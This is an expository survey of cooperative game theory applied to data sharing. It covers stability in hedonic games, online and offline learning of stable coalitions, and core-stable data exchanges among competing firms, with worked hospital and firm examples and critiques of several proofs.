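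In anonymous games, a random coalition drawn from n players nearly always has close to n/2 members. The algorithm finds the size in this range that most players like best and puts as many of them as possible in groups of that size. With single-peaked preferences, the share of coalitions that can still block is guaranteed to be at most 4/2^(n/4). For thirty hospitals, this is up to 2.2% of coalitions, or about 24 million.

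For fractional games with values of 0 and 1, the proof supplies n^(1/3)/124 players who are hard to win over. This number is at least one only when n is at least 1,906,624, so the theorem as proved gives no guarantee for any realistic number of hospitals. The guarantees also fail for arbitrary distributions. There is an anonymous game with seven players and an empty core, and if the distribution D covers only that game's coalitions, the probability of drawing a blocking coalition cannot always be below 1/128.

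Fioravanti and colleagues also note that the algorithm for anonymous games can leave players worse off than they would be alone. Only 30 of the roughly one billion coalitions of thirty hospitals are singletons, so ε would barely change even if every hospital wanted to leave. For example, if each hospital in a group of s has a cost of 5/s + (s − 1), its cost is 9.5 in a group of ten but 5 alone. They think they could fix this if players know their value alone, but ε would be larger.

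### Learning by joining groups

Cohen and Agmon replace the fixed sample with T rounds of play. In each round, every player enters one of n rooms, and players in the same room form a coalition. Each pair of players has a symmetric value between −1 and 1 that varies randomly around a fixed, unknown average. After each round, the players post their choices and observations on a shared platform.

Nash regret measures how far the players are from stability while they learn. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the most that any one player could gain in expectation by changing its own choice in that round.

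| Round | Partition | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2,3} | 0.2, if hospital 3 goes alone |
| 2 | {1,3}, {2} | 0.1, if hospital 1 joins hospital 2 |
| 3 | {1,2}, {3} | 0 |

The Nash regret after three rounds is 0.3. If the average regret per round falls to ε, there was at least one round in which no player could have gained more than ε by switching groups alone, although the players may not know which round it was.

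When players observe a value for each partner, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For each pair, take the average of the values observed so far.
2. Add a bonus of √(2n log(4(n² + 1)T/δ)/N), where N is the number of rounds the pair has spent together, or 1 if there have been none.
3. In the game with these optimistic values, simulate moves until no player can gain more than 1/T by moving.
4. Form the resulting partition and record the new observations.

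The bonus makes players try partners they know little about. With a bonus of 4/√N after N rounds, a partner with an average of 0.3 over 100 rounds would be rated 0.7, and one with an average of 0.1 over 25 rounds would be rated 0.9.

Both members of a pair have met each other the same number of times, so the optimistic values are symmetric and the game still has a potential function. Finding an exactly Nash-stable partition is PLS-complete, so step 3 finds an approximately stable one by ignoring gains below 1/T. If no player's optimistic utility exceeds W in absolute value, this takes at most nWT moves. For thirty hospitals and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 30 million moves, which a computer can simulate without training any model.

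Cohen and Agmon prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash regret over T rounds is at most on the order of √(n³T log(n²T/δ)). The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

However, the bonus is very cautious. With thirty hospitals, 1,000 rounds and δ at 5%, an untested pair gets a bonus of 33, though no pair can be worth more than 1. After 1,000 rounds together, the bonus is still 1.04, so every partner looks worth having in every round, no matter how harmful it is. A smaller bonus would work better in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

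The algorithm also assumes that hospitals follow it. A hospital that expects to lose from working with a partner of uncertain value could leave the testing to others and read the results on the platform.

Nash regret can be meaningless when players choose rooms at random. If every hospital picks each room with equal probability, each expects the same company in every room, so none can improve its expected utility by choosing differently. The Nash regret is then zero although nobody has learned anything, and many hospitals will want to move once they see who is in their room. Cohen (2026) points out a solution of this kind in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* and dismisses it because it ignores the players' preferences. Cohen and Agmon's algorithm avoids this problem by computing definite partitions.

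### When players observe only their total

Hospitals that train one model together each get one accuracy figure, with no breakdown by partner. For this case, Cohen and Agmon state a regret bound that is larger than the one for feedback broken down by partner by a factor of √(n³) + 1, or about 165 for thirty hospitals. Their algorithm here keeps a separate average and bonus for every exact coalition.

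The argument for this version appears to have a gap, because it assumes the optimistic totals form a game with a potential function. These totals need not be sums of symmetric pair values. Suppose hospital 1 has rarely worked alone, hospital 2 often has, and hospital 3 harms both. Hospital 1 then gets a large bonus for working alone and hospital 2 a small one. If the bonus for their pair lies in between, hospital 2 wants to join hospital 1, but hospital 1 wants to be alone, so the simulated moves in step 3 may never end.

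Keeping a separate average for each coalition also wastes information, because what the hospitals learn about {1,2} doesn't help them judge {1,2,3}. Each of thirty hospitals belongs to 537 million coalitions, so it is hard to see how the regret could stay polynomial in the number of hospitals. Treating each total as an equation in the unknown pair values would be better. Thirty hospitals have 435 pair values and observe at most 30 totals per round, so they need at least 15 rounds to find all the values, even without noise.

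Cohen and Agmon's later paper, *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation*, removes the shared platform. Each player learns only from its own experience, using one observation per round, and the regret is still close to the best possible. Their earlier paper, *Online Learning of Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, has a central learner that forms the groups and tries to minimise total cost, not to make the groups stable.

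### Learning from a record of past groups

Experimenting with groups may be too expensive. Cohen gives the example of a consulting firm that cannot run trial projects and has only evaluations of past ones. The value of each pair of players is again unknown and symmetric, but a player may belong to several groups at once, and a pair's value may differ between groups. For each outcome, the algorithm estimates how much players could gain by moving, using optimistic values for the moves and pessimistic ones for the outcome itself. It then chooses the outcome with the smallest estimate.

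If the record contains a value for each partner, Cohen requires that, for some Nash-stable outcome, it include each group at every size the group can have after one player changes its choice. Cohen states that this condition is sufficient, and also necessary in the sense that without it there are games on which every algorithm fails, however long the record is.

The condition does not seem sufficient, because it does not require that particular players have been in the same group. Suppose four hospitals each join one of two consortia. Both consortia have had one, two and three members at different times, but hospitals 1 and 2 have never been in the same consortium, and every recorded pair value is 0. Any Nash-stable partition puts hospitals 1 and 2 together if they are worth 1 to each other, and keeps them apart if they are worth −1. The record meets the condition and is the same in both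 cases.

The condition is not always necessary either. If a pair's value is the same in every group, a record of the grand coalition with a value for each partner contains all the information needed. The proof of necessity must therefore rely on values that change with the group, as in Cohen's main experiments, where they increase with group size.

If the record contains only totals, even Cohen requires more than covering the sizes, because a hospital that has always worked with hospitals 2 and 3 together cannot tell which of them helped. The record must be about as informative as direct observations of every single-player move from some Nash-stable outcome. Cohen then estimates the pair values by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large estimates.

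The guaranteed precision improves with the square root of the number of records, but it starts out very loose. With ten players, five possible groups, favourable past data and 99% confidence, guaranteeing that nobody can gain more than 0.1 takes about 1.4 quadrillion records. Cohen's tests on artificial data, which used 100 to 30,000 records, came close to stability when the past groups were random but not when only one player had varied its choice.

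### When each observation is a training run

None of these papers tests its method on groups that train models. The online and offline guarantees also assume that a group's value to a member is the sum of the member's values for each partner, but each additional similar partner helps a hospital less than the one before. Pair values learned in small groups would therefore overestimate the value of large groups.

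Noise increases the number of observations needed. If observations can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a standard bound requires 738 of them to estimate one pair's average within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Training results usually vary less, and in Hasan's experiment five runs per coalition were enough to get the sign of most pair values right.

Checking one proposed partition takes much less computation than learning the whole game. Suppose thirty hospitals consider three groups of ten. To test Nash stability, a coordinator needs to train the three groups, each of the 30 hospitals alone, and the 60 groups of eleven formed by moving one hospital. The results from these 93 coalitions are also enough to test individual stability, because they include how each move would affect the receiving hospitals. Neither test requires an assumption about how values combine. At the pace of Hasan's experiment,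 with 25 runs for each coalition, the training would take about half a day, although larger groups would need longer. If the partition fails, the coordinator has to choose another and repeat most of the training.

The test for groups that would leave together is easy to run only because it allows some blocking coalitions, and hospitals that want to leave will look for those coalitions rather than draw partners at random.

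Past records are also a biased sample, because hospitals have mostly worked with partners they expected to benefit from, so the records will contain few of the pairs that harm each other. Cohen's analysis allows the past groups to follow any distribution that meets the conditions, but it assumes that each entry is an independent draw from it. A consortium that renews its contract every year with the same members adds many entries but very little information about other hospitals.

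## Firms that exchange parts of their data and compete for customers

In a hedonic game, each data holder belongs wholly to one group and is indifferent to what the other groups do. Firms, however, can give a partner only some of their records, or exchange data with two partners who don't exchange with each other, and they may lose customers when a rival's model improves. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (Song, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) lets each firm choose how much of its data to give to each of the others. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) keeps this choice and adds competition for customers.

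### Sharing a fraction of the data

In the model of Song and colleagues, firm i gives firm j a fraction xᵢⱼ of its data, from 0 to 1. Firm j may train its own model on these records, for instance by asking firm i for the gradients they produce, but may not pass them on. A firm's utility is its gain from the data it receives minus the burden of giving data, such as lost privacy or the work of preparing the records.

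For example, a firm that estimates an average from 100 records with a variance of 10 has an error of 0.1. If a similar firm shares 50 of its own 100 records, the error falls to 0.067. If it shares all 100, the error falls to 0.05, so the first 50 records provide two-thirds of the reduction.

A group of firms blocks an exchange if its members could all be strictly better off by exchanging data only among themselves. An exchange is core-stable if no group blocks it. In a core-stable exchange, no firm has a negative utility, and no other exchange is better for everyone. Unlike in a hedonic game, the members of a group can choose among many exchanges with different utilities.

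### How fractions break a cycle

Song and colleagues give an example with three firms in which no exchange is core-stable. A firm gains nothing from a partner's data until it has nearly all of them, and giving data to both of the others costs more than a firm could ever gain. Apart from exchanging nothing, this leaves five exchanges to consider:

| Exchange | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
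| 1 and 2 swap all their data | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 swap all their data | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 3 swap all their data | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 gives to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| 1 gives to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | −1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The three swaps reproduce the three-player cycle, so in every pair one firm leaves to swap with the third. In each of the last two exchanges, one firm loses by exchanging and would rather stop. If no firms exchange data, any two gain by starting. Each of these departures raises the utility of every departing firm by about 1/8 or more, so no arrangement is stable even if firms ignore small gains.

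Now suppose that gains and costs are proportional to the fraction given, and that each firm gives half of its data to each of the others. Every firm then gets half of 1/4 plus half of 1/8, which is 3/16. No two firms would both prefer a full swap with each other, because one of them would get only 1/8, so the cycle of swaps does not arise. The firms might still prefer other proportions, so this exchange need not be core-stable.

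Song and colleagues prove that a core-stable exchange always exists if gains are concave and costs are convex. Concave gains mean that each extra record helps no more than the one before, and convex costs mean that each extra record costs no less. The proof shows that the firms pass Scarf's test for balanced families. Let δ(S) be the weight of coalition S in such a family and xᵢⱼ(S) the fractions its members would exchange to secure their listed payoffs. The firms mix these exchanges, so that firm i gives firm j the fraction

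xᵢⱼ = sum of δ(S) · xᵢⱼ(S) over the coalitions S that contain both firms.

The weights of each firm's coalitions add up to 1, so no fraction exceeds 1. Each firm gives and receives a weighted average of what it would give and receive in its coalitions. With concave gains and convex costs, the utility of this average is at least the average of the utilities, so each firm gets at least its listed payoff. Players in a hedonic game cannot mix coalitions in this way.

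Song and colleagues add that the result also holds when a partner's records do harm, as long as gains remain concave and costs convex.

### Thresholds and fixed costs

The theorem fails if either condition is missing, even with three firms and no sudden jumps in gains or costs. In one counterexample, costs are convex but a partner's data are worthless until a firm has nearly all of them. This might happen with a model for a rare complication, if the model needs a minimum number of cases to be useful. Exchanging half the data then gains the firms nothing, so they return to the cycle.

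In the other counterexample, gains are proportional to the data received, but the cost of supplying a partner reaches its full amount once the firm shares a tiny fraction of its data, and then stays the same. A legal agreement has such a cost if it takes the same work whether it covers 1% of the records or all of them. Supplying both partners again costs too much, so a firm that supplies anyone might as well give all its data to one partner.

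Both kinds of exception seem fairly common among data holders. Song and colleagues defend the assumption of convex costs by noting that a firm can start with the records that cost it least to share, but the firm still bears the cost of setting up the partnership.

Without the two conditions, deciding whether a core-stable exchange exists is NP-hard. The proof joins the three-firm example to a network of firms that represents a 3-SAT formula. Data can circulate through the network only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The firm for a clause must supply data to one neighbour and to one more firm for each false term in the clause. It can supply at most three firms, but would have to supply four if all three terms were false.

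One firm belongs to both the network and the three-firm example, and it earns far more in the network. If the formula has a solution, this firm stays in the network, the other two firms in the example swap data with each other, and the exchange is core-stable. If the formula has no solution, the network breaks up and all three firms return to the cycle.

### Finding an exchange that must exist

Even when both conditions hold, finding a core-stable exchange is PPAD-hard. The proof starts from fractional hypergraph matching, a problem in which players divide their time among groups. Each player ranks the groups it belongs to. Each group gets a number between 0 and 1, the share of time its members spend together, and no player's shares may add up to more than 1. The division is stable if every group has a member who already spends all its time in groups it likes at least as much as that one.

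In the three-player cycle, the division of time is stable if each pair spends half the time together. Player 2 would not agree to spend more time with player 1, because it spends the other half with player 3, whom it prefers. A stable division always exists, but finding one to within a tiny error is PPAD-complete, even if every group has three members and no player belongs to more than three groups.

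Song and colleagues turn this problem into a data exchange as follows:

1. Each player becomes a firm that can give away the equivalent of one complete data set for free. Anything beyond that is prohibitively expensive, so the limit acts as the player's time.
2. Each group gets two extra firms, a group firm and a go-between. The go-between trades with the group firm and the three players. Its gain depends on the smallest fraction it receives, and its cost on the largest fraction it gives. In a core-stable exchange, one can therefore treat all the fractions traded within a group as nearly equal, and their common size stands for the time the group spends together.
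3. Each player's firm gains more per unit of data from the groups that the player prefers.

If all three players in a group wanted to spend all their time there, they and the two extra firms would block the exchange by raising their fractions to 1. So in a core-stable exchange, at least one player in each group does not want to. Suppose a player gains 1,100 per unit from its favourite group, 1,099 from the second and 1,000 from the third, and it turns down a full-time place in the second. If it spends a share s of its time in the first two groups, it gains at most 1,000 + 100s. This must be at least the 1,099 it turned down, so s is at least 0.99. Larger differences between the gains bring s as close to 1 as the proof needs.

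The blocking groups in this construction have five members, so the problem remains hard if only small groups can leave. Even checking a given exchange is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

Scarf's proof also gives a method of calculation, called a pivoting algorithm, which Song and colleagues adapt:

1. For each coalition of a chosen size, list the utilities that it could give its members, rounded to a grid.
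2. Choose two collections from this list, each with as many outcomes as there are firms. One has weights that add up to 1 for every firm. The other is chosen so that every outcome on the list gives some member no more than that member's worst outcome in the collection.
3. Replace one outcome at a time, alternating between the collections, until the two are the same.
4. Mix the exchanges behind these outcomes according to the weights.

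Mixing gives every firm at least its worst outcome in the collection, so no outcome on the list blocks the result.

Song and colleagues tested the method on a map of New York's streets. Each firm wanted to estimate the delays on one route and had between four and nine samples for each road along it. Firms whose routes overlapped could exchange samples. With 27 firms, making the list took between 2.5 minutes and 2.7 hours, and the pivoting took between 2 seconds and 2 minutes. The pivoting made 238 replacements on average and never more than 1,434, although the number could be exponential in theory.

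The tests covered only coalitions of three firms, so a larger coalition might still block the result. Gains below 0.1 also did not count. That tolerance is large, because a firm's gain is the reduction in its total variance, which starts below 1 on average for a firm with ten roads.

### When a partner is also a rival

Song and colleagues suspected that core stability would be unlikely if one firm's better model harmed another. Tan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues handle such conflicts with a rule that keeps competitors from helping each other. Tang and colleagues instead let the firms decide for themselves. In their model, a firm's utility is its share of the customers, which rises with its own accuracy and falls with that of its rivals. Sharing data harms a firm only by helping a rival.

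When firms compete, a firm that considers leaving an exchange has to predict what the others will do. Tang and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the firms outside a departing group share all their data with each other and none with the group. A group therefore blocks an exchange only if all its members would gain even against the strongest possible rivals.

Suppose four firms have equal amounts of data, all customers choose the most accurate firm, and tied firms divide the customers equally. In this and the following examples, a firm's accuracy is the number of complete data sets it receives from others. If firms 1, 2 and 3 share all their data with each other, each has an accuracy of 2 and a third of the market, while firm 4 has no customers.

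Firms 1 and 2 might consider leaving to split the market between them. But firms 3 and 4 would then share data too, all four would tie at an accuracy of 1, and each would get a quarter of the market, so firms 1 and 2 stay. They would leave if they expected firms 3 and 4 to do nothing, so core stability in this sense depends on the outsiders being able to cooperate quickly.

### Customers who all choose the best predictor

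When every customer chooses the most accurate firm, a core-stable exchange always exists. A group is viable if its members can all reach the same accuracy and the outsiders cannot exceed it even by sharing all their data with each other. Only viable groups can block an exchange, because a firm below the top accuracy has no customers.

Among the viable groups, take the one whose members would each get the largest market share, choosing the largest group if several tie. Let its members exchange data so that they reach the highest common accuracy they can, while the outsiders share all their data with each other. Suppose another group T blocks this exchange.

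- If T includes a member of the chosen group, this member gains by leaving. The members of T would then get a larger share than those of the chosen group, which contradicts the choice.
- If T includes no such member, each group is among the other's outsiders, so neither can exceed the other's accuracy and they tie. Together they would form a larger viable group whose members get at least as large a share, which also contradicts the choice.

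If no group is viable, nothing can block any exchange. The proof assumes only that accuracy changes continuously with the data and never falls when a firm receives more. Fractions matter because some firms in a group may learn more than their partners from the same records. Such a firm has to accept fewer records, or it would take all the customers.

The stable exchange can shut out many firms. With thirty identical firms, a group of 16 reaches an accuracy of 15, while the other 14 reach 13. Each of the 16 gets a sixteenth of the market and the rest get nothing. Customers also lose, because their model uses data from 15 partners when it could have used data from 29.

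### Customers who respond gradually

In practice some customers stay with a less accurate firm because they know the brand or like the service. Tang and colleagues model this by giving firm i, with accuracy Pᵢ, the market share

g(Pᵢ) / (sum of g(Pⱼ) over all firms j),

where g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. Suppose there are three identical firms and g(P) = P.

- If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. Firms 1 and 2 gain by leaving together, since each then gets half.
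- Firm 3 now has no customers. It offers firm 1 all its data in return for a tenth of firm 1's. Firm 1's share rises to 91%, and firm 3 gets 9%.
- Firm 2 is now without customers, and it swaps all its data with firm 3. Each of them gets half.

Firm 3's offer would be pointless if all customers chose the best predictor, because firm 3 would still have none.

No exchange among the three firms is core-stable. In any exchange, the two firms with the smallest shares together have at most two-thirds of the market. If they leave, the third firm receives no data and has no customers, so the two get the whole market. They can divide it in any proportion by giving each other unequal amounts of data, so both can raise their share by a factor of at least 1.5.

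Tang and colleagues call an exchange β-core-stable if no group can raise every member's share by more than a factor of β. For identical firms, they prove that the smallest possible β is the largest value, over all group sizes k, of

n · g(k − 1) / [(n − k) · g(n − k − 1) + k · g(k − 1)],

where the first term in the brackets is zero if k = n. When all firms share everything, the exchange achieves this β. For three firms β is 1.5, whatever the function g. For thirty firms with g(P) = P it is 1.22, because 21 of them could leave and raise their shares from 3.3% to 4.1% each. As the number of firms grows, β approaches 1.207, or 1.333 if g(P) = P². So even an approximately core-stable exchange does not exist if the tolerance is smaller than this.

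This calculation assumes that a firm's own data add nothing to its accuracy, so a firm without partners has no customers. Suppose instead that a firm's own data count as much as a partner's. If two of the three firms leave the full exchange together, their market shares then rise only from 33% to 40%. With g(P) = P there is still no core-stable exchange among the three, but the firms have less reason to leave.

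### Equal division of revenue

Unequal deals can prevent a core-stable exchange from existing, so Tang and colleagues consider a rule under which the members of each group divide their total revenue equally. They prove that a core-stable exchange then exists by repeatedly forming the group with the highest revenue per member among the remaining firms, assuming that everyone outside the group shares all their data. This is essentially the top coalition procedure, and the same argument shows that no group blocks the result.

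The proof also has to account for outsiders' effect on a group's revenue. A firm's actual revenue can only be higher than the procedure's estimate, because the outsiders end up in separate groups and share less data than the procedure assumed.

With three firms, firms 1 and 2 form a pair. If firm 3 offered firm 1 all its data, the two would have to split the whole market equally, so firm 1 would still get half. With thirty firms and g(P) = P, the procedure forms a group of 21, whose members each get 4.1% of the market, and a group of nine, whose members each get 1.6%.

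The rule also has to apply to groups that break away. If firms 1 and 3 could leave and each keep its own revenue, the original problem would return. Competing firms may also find it hard to pool revenue without breaking competition law.

### Simulations with housing data

When customers choose the best predictor, the proof that a core-stable exchange exists relies on selecting a particular group. Finding that group is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best choice. There may still be a fast way to find some other core-stable exchange.

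Tang and colleagues propose a simple method called the peeling algorithm. It starts with all the firms sharing all their data and repeatedly removes the least accurate firm. At each stage, it checks whether the lowest accuracy in the remaining group is higher than any accuracy that all members of a rival group could reach. It returns the smallest group that passes this check.

One test of the algorithm used California Housing, a set of 20,640 records with eight features for predicting house prices. Each of twelve firms had some of the records and some of the features, such as income or location, so it needed data from firms with the other features. The algorithm found a core-stable exchange in all 30 instances based on this data set. In 200 synthetic instances, where the usefulness of each kind of data to each firm was random, it found one in 89%. With up to 30 firms, it took less than 0.015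 seconds.

The 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Accuracy in these tests also came from a formula, not from training a model for each exchange. The formula estimates how much one record of each kind helps a firm, and sets the firm's accuracy according to the kind of data it lacks most.

### Choosing how much data to contribute

Both models take each firm's data as given, as a hedonic game does. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) instead lets data holders choose how many samples to collect, and each wants to reach a target accuracy with as few as possible. In a stable equilibrium, every holder reaches its target and none could do so with fewer samples. Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose three holders in a ring can each collect one sample or none, and each is satisfied if it or the holder before it has a sample. At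 least two must collect for everyone to be satisfied, but then one collector comes right after another and could stop.

Stable equilibria exist if holders can adjust their contributions continuously and a holder's own data always help it at a steady enough rate, but even the best equilibrium can need on the order of √k times as many samples as full cooperation among k holders. In Blum and colleagues' test on handwritten characters, a holder that cut its contribution to a quarter under ordinary federated averaging still reached its target 94% of the time. When the server asked for more samples only from holders that were short of their targets, such a holder reached its target 45% of the time.

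*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) describes a way to discourage such free riding without payments, in which any two holders swap records one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. Suppose a holder's error is 10 divided by its number of records, and each record costs 0.1 to collect. Alone, it collects 10 records, and its error and collection cost add up to 2. Two such holders can each collect about 7 records and end up with about 14, which lowers the total to 1.41 each. Collecting 5 each is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by collecting records that the other will not match, but it leaves both worse off, at 1.50.

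Hakim and colleagues prove that equilibria always exist under this rule, that the largest equilibrium is best for everybody, and that a computer can find it in time proportional to the square of the number of holders. They assume that everyone's records come from the same source, so the rule does not address bias. Procaccia and colleagues allow for different sources. In their method, a planner decides how many samples each holder should collect and reimburses the cost, which gives holders no reason to misreport their data. The planner's choice is within a logarithmic factor of the cheapest one, but somebody has to fund the reimbursements.
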